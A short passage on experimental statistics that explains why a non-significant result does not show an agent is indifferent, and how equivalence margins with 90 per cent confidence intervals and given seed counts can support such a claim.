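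A non-significant result doesn't show that the agent is indifferent, since the test may have had too few seeds to detect a bias. To support a claim of indifference, the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable and show that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin. If the true difference is zero and the runs have a correlation of 0.5, the experimenter needs about 36 seeds for an 80 per cent chance of success with a margin of 5 points, and about 216 with a margin of 2.
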